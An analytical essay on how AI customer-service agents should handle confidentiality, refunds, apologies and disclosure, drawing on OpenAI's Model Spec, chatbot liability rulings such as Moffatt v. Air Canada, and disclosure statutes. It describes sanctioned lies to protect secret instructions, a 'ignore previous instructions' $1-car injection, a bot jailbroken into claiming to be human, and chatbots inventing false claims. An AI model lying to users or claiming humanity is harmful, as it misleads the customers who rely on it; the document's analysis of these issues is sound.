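In the example, a model has a strictly confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". When a user asks whether its instructions include the word, the model declines to answer. The user then quotes the beginning of the instruction and asks whether the model recognises it. Refusing would give the secret away, because the model would not have refused if the guess had been wrong. The model instead replies vaguely that the words could be the start of a phrase or part of a longer quotation, which OpenAI classes as a lie of omission. Finally, the user demands a yes or no on whether the model has seen the text recently. The approved answer is "NO", which OpenAI classes as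 a lie of commission.

Such questions are ordinary in a price negotiation, though OpenAI expects them to be extremely rare in normal use and to come mostly from people trying to trick the model. A buyer who wants 40 room-nights may well ask whether the hotel's minimum is $110, then $100, then $90. If the hotel has marked its $90 minimum as confidential, the ranking would allow the agent to answer the last question with a false "no" when nothing else would keep the secret.

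The hotel can avoid that situation by telling its agent to decline *every* question about its minimum. OpenAI permits the lie only as a last resort, and an agent that always declines never reaches that point. "Never discuss our minimum rates, even to correct a wrong guess" is a better instruction than "Our minimum is $90. This is strictly confidential." An agent given only the second instruction might truthfully say that the minimum isn't $110, and then have to either lie or reveal the minimum when asked about $90.

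The Spec makes no such allowance for white lies. In OpenAI's example, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model may not assure him that she will. A kind employee might tell a white lie to a tired guest at checkout, such as "I'm sure the manager will approve the rest." An agent that follows the Spec should say that it doesn't know what the manager will decide.

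### Limits on refunds and prices

A root rule requires the model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope sets out which tasks the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI allows no exceptions, even when exceeding the scope would apparently help the user. An agent with a $100 refund limit may not refund a guest $240, however strong the guest's case. It should explain that the refund exceeds its scope and seek approval.

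OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, end time and maximum cost. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. Any agents it passes work to have to keep to the same limits.

The rule fits a personal assistant better than a hotel's representative. In the main example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and waits for her agreement before booking. There the agent spends the money of the person it is talking to, whereas in the hotel's chat it talks to a guest and spends the hotel's money. The rule lets "the original user or developer" approve a wider scope, but the guest can't raise her own refund limit, because her instructions rank below the hotel's. She still can't see the limit, though, and whether the agent had apparent authority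 depends on what the hotel has shown her.

The rule is also weak on promises. Its examples of what a scope should limit are time, money, data and access, so a maximum cost of $100 would not prevent a written promise of $240, and neither would a cap in the payment tool. The agent should still see that the hotel wouldn't want the promise, because another root rule requires it to follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter. A careful hotel would not rely on that and would write that the agent may refund up to $100 and may not promise or predict anything more.

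OpenAI illustrates a model's duty to follow the spirit of its instructions with an agent that sells cars from a catalogue. A customer tells it to ignore its previous instructions and sell him a car for $1. The dealer never wrote a rule against $1 sales, but the model should infer one and refuse. A polite request for 10% off is harder to judge, because some dealers expect to haggle and others never do, and the catalogue doesn't show which kind this dealer is. When the model is unsure, OpenAI wants it to ask before doing anything costly, which works only if the dealer has somebody available to answer.

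The example closest to the cold room involves Acme again. The company tells its agent that it may not give discounts or refunds, which an in-store associate has to approve, and that it should use empathetic language when explaining this to people with complaints. The agent must keep these instructions secret, but it may tell customers who ask about the rule on discounts and refunds. It refuses when a customer demands to see the instructions, but when he asks whether it is allowed to provide refunds, it says that it isn't and that an in-store associate must approve them.

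That is a good answer because the agent tells the customer the limits of its authority and who can do more. The representative in Woodward's exception likewise discloses the facts about her authority. But Acme's permission covers only customers who ask. A customer who asks for his money back and hears only a sympathetic "I'm unable to do that" may conclude that Acme has turned him down, when nobody with the power to decide has looked at his case. Acme could fix this by telling the agent to mention the associate every time.

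The secret instruction to sound empathetic is less of a problem. Shops give their staff similar instructions, and an agent can sound warm without saying anything about whether the customer will get a refund. But because of the instruction, the customer shouldn't take the agent's sympathy as a sign that the company accepts his complaint.

The Spec also forbids the model to mislead users by quietly applying a business's hidden instructions when those instructions materially change the answer. In OpenAI's example, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving kilometres without comment would violate the Spec.

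Suppose the hotel tells its agent to offer vouchers and never cash. The guest asks for her $240 back, and the agent replies, "I can offer you a $100 voucher." She may reasonably conclude that the hotel doesn't give cash refunds at all. Under this rule, the agent should add that it can't arrange cash refunds in this chat. Saying so does the hotel little harm and lets the guest decide whether to ask to speak to someone else.

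This rule has an exception for instructions that the developer has marked as confidential. A hotel that wants its guests to believe vouchers are the only remedy can therefore exempt the agent by adding a line to its instructions. Honest businesses have reasons to keep instructions confidential, for example to stop fraudsters from learning how they check claims. But the exception also covers businesses that only want to keep customers from learning what they could ask for.

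The Spec does not require the agent to be neutral between the business and its customers. In one example, a store tells its agent not to bring up other stores and to steer questions about them back to its own products, and the agent should comply. OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI, but a hotel may have its agent recommend a more expensive room.

### Apologies and the question "Are you a person?"

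Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that makes a significant error should acknowledge it immediately and then correct it or ask how to proceed. A hotel's agent that has promised a guest $240 when its limit was $100 should therefore tell her at once, before she relies on the figure. Because the promise also went against the hotel's instructions, the agent must stop and bring in a human, as the Spec requires of any model that has acted outside the chain of command. The Spec doesn't say which human, so the hotel needs to have arranged a handover. Whether the hotel still owes the $240 is a legal question.

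The Spec has no specific rule on admitting the *organisation's* fault, but its general rules on accuracy partly cover it. The model should make only correct factual claims and express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does. For the heating, that suggests a reply such as, "The log shows that someone reported a fault yesterday. I can't tell whether reception knew when they gave you the room."

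The hotel can reasonably leave the question of fault to a manager, who can ask the engineer what happened. The agent can then honestly say, "A manager will have to look into the cause", as long as a manager really will. But an instruction to deny fault whatever the log shows would sometimes require the agent to say something it can see is false.

The agent has more freedom to express sympathy. OpenAI tells the model not to pretend to have feelings, but many of the replies it gives as compliant examples contain phrases such as "I'm so sorry", including one to a user whose father has died. When a user who is feeling sad asks how the model is doing, it may say that it is chugging along as always, but it may not say that it feels down too. By the same standard, the hotel's agent can write "I'm sorry you had such a cold night", but not "I felt awful when I read your message." OpenAI also advises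 one apology per context, which would stop an agent from apologising in every message while offering nothing.

The same passage forbids the model to pretend to be human. If the guest asks whether she is talking to a person, the agent should by default say that she isn't. The Spec doesn't require the agent to announce this beforehand. OpenAI discourages frequent reminders that the user is talking to an AI, because they waste time and some people find them condescending. It allows ordinary pleasantries, such as an answer to "How are you?", where there is no risk of the user mistaking the model for a human.

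Many companies give their agents a human name. If the hotel's instructions begin "You are Anna from the guest relations team", the agent should still answer truthfully when a guest asks whether it is human. The rule against pretending to be human is a user-level default, which only an explicit instruction can override, and giving the agent a name doesn't explicitly tell it to lie. "If guests ask, say you are a human employee" would be explicit, and no root rule specifically forbids it. But the model must also operate within applicable law, and that rule ranks above the developer's instructions, so a statute that requires disclosure should override the hotel's instruction. Where no such statute applies, the guest depends on the contract between the hotel and OpenAI.

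### A business that orders its agent to deceive

OpenAI's specification openly shows that a business can order its models to mislead people. In one example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and doesn't want its users to know. It tells Fred to say he doesn't know or to deflect the question. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the compliant reply is, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The claim to be unsure is false, since Fred's instructions contain the answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, credits the document with "a refreshing honesty and clarity", and the Fred example deserves some of that praise because OpenAI could easily have left it out.

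Fred's secret is small, since companies often keep their suppliers confidential and Fred admits to being a bot. But the rule doesn't limit the permission to small secrets. The ban on lying is a user-level default, so a hotel could override it with "Tell guests that nobody reported a fault" or "Tell buyers we cannot go below $110." The ban exists partly to protect the guest, but the hotel, which has the strongest motive to deceive her, can switch it off without her knowledge.

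The ban on illegal conduct provides some protection because it is a root rule, so a model should refuse a hotel that plainly instructs it to defraud guests. But the model often can't tell whether a lie is illegal. A false statement about the heating may amount to fraud or have no legal consequence, depending on what the hotel knew and what the guest lost. American lawyers are generally allowed to misstate the lowest price their client would accept, so a model would have little reason to treat that lie as illegal.

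OpenAI addresses deception in a separate document, its *Usage policies* (2026), which businesses accept when they use its services. Beside the Fred example, OpenAI writes that the model should comply without trying to "police the truth", but that a business which uses the model's output to mislead others may be violating those policies. The version in force since 20 November 2026 forbids customers to use the services to manipulate or deceive people, and names deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation. A customer who breaks the rules may lose access. Under this arrangement, the hotel's agent should obey the order to deny the fault report, and OpenAI should then penalise the hotel for giving it.

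OpenAI argues in the Spec that some abuses, such as spam and scams, are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on how people use a text after the model writes it. A model drafting an advertisement can't check whether the product exists. If it refused whenever a claim might be false, it would obstruct many honest businesses.

The hotel's case is different because the agent itself delivers the lie. It has the log and the guest's question, and she will read its answer within seconds. If the instruction is to deny any report, the model has all the information it needs to recognise the deception. Refusing at that moment would also do more good than a penalty months later, which would not return her money.

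The policies are also vague about how much deception they forbid. They prohibit "deceit" without qualification, yet OpenAI approves of Fred. Commenting on another example, in which a developer has the model argue one side of a political question, OpenAI writes that the policies forbid "some forms of intentional deception" but doesn't list them. Hiding a supplier's name is apparently acceptable and cheating a customer out of a refund presumably isn't, but a business that wants its agent to quote a false minimum price can't tell from either document whether OpenAI would object.

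OpenAI's usage policies contain no general duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but the bans on deceit and impersonation would probably cover an agent that claims to be a human employee when someone sincerely asks. OpenAI also forbids customers to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials, so a clinic's agent can't introduce itself as a nurse. The rule is stricter for at least one speech product. OpenAI's *Service terms* require customers of Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, to disclose clearly that the speech is AI-generated. A hotel that used it for phone calls would have to tell callers, though its chat agent could wait until somebody asked.

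Another rule protects some outsiders whether or not they know they are dealing with an AI. OpenAI prohibits businesses from automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, insurance and credit. The rule covers steps that materially affect a person's rights or access to essential services. An employer's agent could presumably arrange an interview on its own, but a human would have to review a rejection. A $240 hotel refund is probably too small to require review.

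Similar rules apply if the guest sends her own agent. ChatGPT agent carries out tasks online for its user. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* forbids people to use it to deceive others for financial gain, or to impersonate individuals or organisations without consent or legal right. A guest who had it claim compensation for a cold night that never happened would be breaking OpenAI's rules, as would the hotel if it denied that a guest's room had been cold when it had.

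Enforcement depends on somebody noticing the misuse. OpenAI says that it monitors use of its services and offers a way to report misuse. The model won't report the hotel, because the Spec forbids it to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. The guest could complain, but she would first have to discover that the agent had lied. She would also have to know that it runs on an OpenAI model, which Fred's instructions conceal.

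OpenAI could close most of this gap without making its models judge every claim a business makes. It could still let developers have an agent withhold information, so Fred could keep his supplier secret and a hotel could refuse to discuss its minimum rates. It could also add two root rules. The first would bar an agent from claiming to be human when someone sincerely asks. The second would bar it from misstating facts that determine what the business owes the person it is talking to. Because the model would sometimes misjudge what a business owes, the second rule would need to be limited to statements that contradict records the agent has read, which would cover the heating log.

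## What tribunals and courts have decided

A guest misled by the hotel's agent can sue the hotel, though she can't enforce OpenAI's rules. The best-known decision on such a claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions alone. Jake Moffatt, the customer, had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

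### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had to leave immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the site, on which Air Canada stated that it did not give the reduced rate to people who asked for it after their trip.

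Moffatt paid $794.98 for a flight the next day and, on 16 November, $845.38 for a flight home (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt also phoned the airline on the 11th, and later told the tribunal that an employee had said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee had explained when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November, the day before the flight home, so the request may have been in time for that flight even under the rule on the linked page, though the tribunal did not discuss this.

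The two sides exchanged emails until February 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay the refund. It later told the tribunal that it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it.

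### Five things to prove

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, though Moffatt had not used the term. Citing a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision, he required Moffatt to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

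Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care because of its commercial relationship with them. It had to take reasonable care that what it told them was accurate and not misleading. The chatbot's statement contradicted the page it linked to, and the airline had already admitted that the chatbot's wording was misleading.

On negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, but it did not explain why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since a customer can't know which part of a website is right.

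As for loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have paid the full fare to fly at the last minute. This was consistent with Moffatt having looked into the reduced fare before booking and then pursued the refund for months.

Air Canada's broadest defence was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also free a company from responsibility for what its human staff say, and the airline gave no reason for it. Rivers thought the argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. Rivers therefore did not need to consider whether the chatbot had actual or apparent authority.

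### From $650.88 to $812.02

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, so he awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights should have cost. Air Canada knew its own bereavement fares but supplied no evidence of them, so he accepted the $380 that Moffatt remembered from the phone call. He added airport charges and taxes, which Moffatt had left out, for a total of $979.48 for both flights. Rivers calculated that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, so the damages were $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the order to $812.02. Rivers did not deduct the coupon, because Air Canada could not show that Moffatt had accepted it.

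The calculation contains two errors, both of which reduced Moffatt's damages. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, and the reduced outward fare with its charges and tax comes to $464.23, not the $474.23 Rivers wrote. Without these errors, the damages would have been $670.88.

### What the decision leaves open

A small-claims ruling binds no other court. This one also concerns a false statement about an existing policy, whereas a contract claim would depend on whether the airline had made a binding promise.

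The difference matters for the guest with the cold room. Suppose the hotel's agent wrongly tells her in the morning, after she has paid for the room and slept in it, that hotel policy entitles her to $240. She loses nothing by believing the agent unless she then drops a card dispute or spends the money. If the agent had told her at midnight that the hotel would pay for a room elsewhere, and she had booked one, her position would be much closer to Moffatt's.

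Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence as a result. An airline that produced a clear term might succeed with that defence.

Nothing in the decision shows that the chatbot used a language model. Air Canada did not explain how it worked, and the conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to scripted replies, one of them wrong or out of date. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, cites a Canadian Bar Association article stating that the chatbot was not developed using AI. If so, the ruling belongs to an older line of decisions about programmed computers. Sookman's examples include a 1972 decision in which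 a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had made.

Sookman's main criticism is that Rivers barely explained why Air Canada was negligent. A company can take reasonable care and still give a wrong answer, and the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. This defence is weak for a scripted chatbot, because anybody who reads the script can find the mistake, but it could decide a case involving a language model. If a hotel tests its agent on 1,000 refund questions without finding an error, and the agent then misstates the policy to a guest, the hotel has a serious argument that it was not careless, even though the guest has been misled just as Moffatt was.

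### A clinic's chatbot in Germany

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, dealt with that kind of argument on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and offered appointments. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025, somebody asked the chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. When asked which specialist title they held, it said they were specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title that doesn't exist in Germany. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training.

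Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, has published the judgment. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot composed its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided what they would say. An outside firm had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own texts, which contained no false claim about the two doctors.

The judges accepted that no person had decided on the individual answers but held that this made no difference, because Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could control how it communicated. They compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a user's answers, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated in 2021 as the operator's own conduct. They also noted that, after a warning letter, Aesthetify had the chatbot instructed to respond neutrally to questions containing *Facharzt*, the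 German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that suppressed the word. They reasoned that since the company could stop the false answers so easily, it clearly had enough influence over them.

On this reasoning the statement was the company's own, so the association did not have to prove carelessness. The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable care. People considering cosmetic surgery are bound to ask about the surgeon's qualifications, and the clinic advertised those of its other doctors. It should have expected the question and the risk that the chatbot would make up an answer, and installed the safeguard before launch. That partly answers Sookman's question about what care requires. A hotel should at least test what its agent tells guests about refunds, cancellations and faults in the room, because guests will ask about them.

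The judges did not decide whether the result would change if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question. That question may apply to a guest who writes "Your policy gives me a full refund, doesn't it?", though people with a complaint often write like that without meaning to trick anybody.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each further breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June 2026.

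No patient had to come forward, which may matter more in practice than the size of the fines. A consumer association can ask a chatbot three questions and sue over the answers. Moffatt needed a screenshot and 15 months to recover $650.88, and many customers would have given up.

### Google's summaries

In LG München I (2026), a Munich Regional Court ruling dated 28 May, two publishers sought an injunction over how Google's AI Overviews described them to users. AI Overviews are summaries that Google's search engine writes in addition to its list of links. In January 2026, a user who searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", as Google's autocomplete suggested, got an overview that began by confirming the suspicion. It associated the publishers with companies they had no connection to and accused them of trapping customers in subscriptions. The first source it cited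 was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

German courts have long held that a search engine operator that merely lists other people's pages has to act only once somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment, but the Munich judges refused because the overview presented its material in its own words and order and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They reasoned that the statements were Google's own, since Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms. The judges also considered that the publishers could not have sued the websites listed as sources instead, because those sites had never made the accusations.

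The judges left open whether Google's duty to check begins only when somebody complains. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges also gave the overview's opinion less protection because an algorithm had generated it and it expressed nobody's belief.

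Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). The ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance. It does not decide what a company owes its customers, but it is relevant to what an agent says about others. If the hotel's agent tells a guest that a named heating contractor did the repair badly, when the log records only a fault, the contractor could have a complaint against the hotel.

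A Hamburg court applied similar reasoning to a claim a chatbot had made up in September 2025, and a Frankfurt court accepted the principle the same month, though the claimant there lost because the summary in question turned out not to be false (PPC Land). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees a pattern in these rulings and concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". German law is probably heading that way, but the Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule on the Hamm appeal.

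DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable American decision as of June 2026. The nearest rule it describes is a 2025 California statute, AB 316, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly at fault. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026), Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha knew of no reported South African chatbot case by October, though they think local courts could well follow *Moffatt*.

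### Should the organisation always answer for its agent?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, welcomed the Munich ruling in a June 2026 *Guardian* article, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* They argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for inaccuracies by the human writers it hires and bound by the contracts its human agents sign. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI even where AI did the job worse. Schneier and Sanders also object to letting a company honour its chatbot's statements only when that suits it.

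The point about incentives is convincing. The comparison with human agents is weaker, because a human agent's signature binds the company only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Schneier and Sanders cite *Moffatt* in support and attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but the phrase comes from Rivers's summary of the airline's argument. Rivers called the chatbot part of a website, and the judges in Hamm called theirs a technical means of communication. Neither decision treated the chatbot as an agent in the legal sense. Both descriptions fit the view that software is a tool of the company using it, which protects customers better than agency law does.

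One objection is that several companies shape what an AI agent does. *AI Agents are not ready* lists trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users, and argues that agency law's picture of one principal and one agent no longer fits. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that its developer has secretly configured to favour retailers who share revenue with it. This is a difficulty for a shopper who relies on such an agent, but less so for the hotel's guest, who has dealt only with the hotel and cannot know who supplied the model. In Hamm, the clinic was held responsible for the contractor that built its chatbot.

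An organisation's suppliers may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers using it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* takes this to mean that a vendor can be directly liable as well as the business that deploys the AI. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

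Wrongs that depend on intention raise a different difficulty. Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, so a law that asks what the speaker intended could excuse whoever uses them. They propose looking instead to the people who design, deploy and use the program. Intention did not matter in *Moffatt*, because negligent misrepresentation requires only carelessness. It would matter if a guest accused a hotel of fraud over a false denial that its agent had made up by itself.

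Liability could also drive useful services away. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) warns that some companies might withdraw from any country whose courts follow the Munich ruling. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI lawyers and doctors may become unprofitable if their operators have to pay for the mistakes, and say they are "OK with this outcome". The cost could be too high for an AI doctor, since a single error can be fatal, but most customer service should be able to bear it. If a hotel's agent handled 10,000 chats a month and one in 1,000 led to a wrong refund of $240, the errors would cost $2,400 a month, probably less than one employee's wages. Hotels are more likely to keep their agents but make them so cautious that guests have to wait for a human to answer simple questions.

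### Whether a warning helps

Many companies display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" beside the chat box. Sookman notes that terms of service commonly disclaim liability for such errors and that Air Canada does not seem to have relied on such terms. McMillan recommends warning users but cautions that a warning may not fully protect the company.

Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, a warning would mainly affect whether the customer's reliance was reasonable. A general warning that some of the agent's answers may be wrong does little to make reliance unreasonable, because the customer still doesn't know which ones. Moffatt was in much the same position with two contradictory pages. The tribunal held Air Canada liable even though the wrong answer included a link to the correct rule.

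The German judges in Hamm were just as sceptical of Aesthetify's argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. They knew of no evidence for this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, because they think machines make fewer mistakes. The judges added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it.

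Google argued in Munich that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. German law already applies this rule to newspapers, whose front pages must be accurate for people who read no further. The judges also said that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Because the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, the ruling doesn't settle whether a prominent warning would have changed the outcome.

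A specific warning should work better. A notice of the agent's $100 refund limit, for example, does not make the rest of the chat worthless. A hotel could similarly say: "The cancellation terms in your booking confirmation apply, even if this assistant describes them differently." That is clearer but harder to defend, because a guest asks about the terms when she finds them hard to follow, and the hotel has invited her to ask. A hotel that knows its agent often gets cancellation terms wrong should stop the agent from explaining them.

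### What the agent should do differently

The rulings determine who pays for a false statement or who must stop making it. They don't specify how the agent should behave, and a company can comply without helping its customers much. Aesthetify's filter, for example, suppresses the word *Facharzt*, which stops the chatbot from calling the two doctors specialists but also from saying in plain German that they are not. A patient who asks now gets a neutral reply, so the clinic avoids a fine but she still doesn't know whether her surgeon has specialist training. An agent meant to treat her fairly would answer "No, neither of them is a specialist in plastic surgery", and the clinic could easily have supplied that sentence.

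If the organisation hasn't given the agent the information it needs to answer a question, the agent should say that it doesn't know. By Aesthetify's account, the chatbot had no text saying that Rick and Nick were specialists, but it answered yes anyway and then offered to book. The offer made matters worse because it invited the patient to act on the answer before she had checked it.

The error in *Moffatt* was different because the chatbot's wrong answer linked to a page with the correct rule. A modern agent can open the page it links to and compare it with its draft answer. If the two conflict, it should tell the customer and find out which rule applies before she pays. "I've seen two different rules on this. Please don't book on the assumption that you can claim later" would have been enough to protect Moffatt. It might also have lost Air Canada a sale, which is a reason for the airline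 to write the instruction in advance rather than leave the choice to the model.

Moffatt bought the second ticket five days after the chat. If someone had corrected the mistake in that time, Moffatt would have known the real price of flying home. Air Canada's representative later promised only to update the chatbot, which would help future customers. An organisation that discovers its agent has been misstating a policy should also search the transcripts and write to the customers who received the wrong answer.

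A smaller lesson from the coupon is that an agent offering a hotel guest a $100 voucher after a complaint should say whether it is a goodwill gesture or a final settlement, and record whether the guest accepts. Otherwise the guest may wrongly think she has given up her claim, and the hotel may wrongly think the dispute is settled.

None of these cases settles whether the hotel's agent should mention the heating log. The chatbot and search cases were about statements a system had made, and no court had to decide what an AI agent must volunteer. The outcomes also didn't depend on whether the customer knew that a machine was answering. In *Moffatt*, both sides assumed that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee.

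## What statutes require on disclosure, human contact and apology

Unlike the customer in *Moffatt*, the guest with the cold room can't tell whether she is talking to a person, so she asks. Her location, and sometimes the size of the hotel company, determines whether the hotel's agent must answer her or should have told her beforehand. The law also varies on whether she can insist on a human or use an apology against the hotel.

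### Announcing, answering and not deceiving

California's AB 410, a bill that never became law, would have required bots to disclose that they were bots, answer truthfully when asked, and not mislead anyone about what they were, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The Assembly passed it 77 to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back in August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

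If the hotel must announce that its agent is an AI, the guest reads "You are chatting with an AI system" before she types anything. If the hotel only has to answer when asked, a guest who doesn't think to ask may never find out. If it only has to avoid deceiving her, the agent doesn't have to say it is an AI as long as nothing in the chat suggests a human, so the hotel can't show a photograph of Anna at the reception desk.

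An announcement is the easiest of these to guarantee, because the hotel can put it in a banner that the model can't change. A truthful answer depends on what the model writes. The committee cites a *WIRED* test of a customer-service bot from Bland AI, which had instructions to disclose that it was an AI. The testers easily got it to claim to be human.

Existing laws combine these duties differently. The EU requires an announcement, Utah requires an answer, and Maine and California forbid different kinds of deception.

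| Law | What triggers the duty | Main exceptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system interacts directly with people | The AI is obvious; some law-enforcement systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California bot law (2019) | Intent to deceive, in order to make a sale or sway a vote | The user of the bot discloses it | None in the section itself |
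| Utah | A customer clearly asks | The AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout | $2,500 per violation |
| Maine (2025) | A reasonable consumer may believe the chatbot is human | Clear notice | $1,000 |
| California AB 1609 (from 2027) | A large company's chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person | Business-only lines, hospitals' health-care messages | $5,000, then $10,000 per violation |

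### The European announcement

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people learn, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the substance of the transparency duties stayed the same. According to CMS, the only Article 50 duty that got extra time was the duty to mark AI-generated content.

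The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a company that builds a chatbot for its own use. A hotel that builds its own chatbot must provide the notice itself. If the hotel subscribes to a finished product, the software company must provide the notice, and the hotel should check that it still appears after the hotel adds its own logo to the chat window.

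The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but they are specific about what counts as notice. It is not enough to include a sentence in the terms and conditions, call the agent an "assistant", or state generally that services on the website use AI.

One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings and gives complaints handling as an example, so the hotel should probably repeat the notice during the guest's chat, for instance when the agent makes its offer. The Commission also reads Article 50 as requiring the agent to identify itself whenever the guest asks or seems confused about what she is talking to.

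An agent that makes bookings, negotiates or handles correspondence must also disclose whom it is acting for. A chat window on the hotel's own website makes this clear enough. Disclosure matters more when a guest's own agent writes to a human receptionist, who should be told both that an AI is writing and that it represents the guest. Article 50 also protects people at work, so the travel buyer negotiating for 40 room-nights must get the same notice as a tourist. Two AI agents dealing with each other need not give notice as long as their messages are not meant to reach a person.

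A provider can leave out the notice if the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It has to show this for its likely audience, which for a hotel is the general public. In a written chat, a language model's reply looks much like a clerk's. The exception may widen as customers come to expect AI in chat windows, but a company that relies on it risks a large fine to save one line of text. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the maximum fines are lower for small and medium-sized firms.

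The duty doesn't cover simple rule-based replies, so it might not have applied to the chatbot in *Moffatt* if that chatbot only matched keywords to scripts. It also doesn't cover messages that an employee has properly reviewed and sent. The hotel isn't exempt just because an employee could have stepped in.

### Waiting for the customer to ask

The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter generally requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only when someone asks clearly and unambiguously. "Am I talking to a person?" meets that test, but "Have you worked there long, Anna?" probably doesn't, even though the customer who asks it mistakenly believes that Anna is a person.

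People in licensed occupations have a stricter duty. They must disclose that they are using AI at the start of any high-risk interaction, such as one that collects health data or gives medical advice people might rely on for a significant personal decision.

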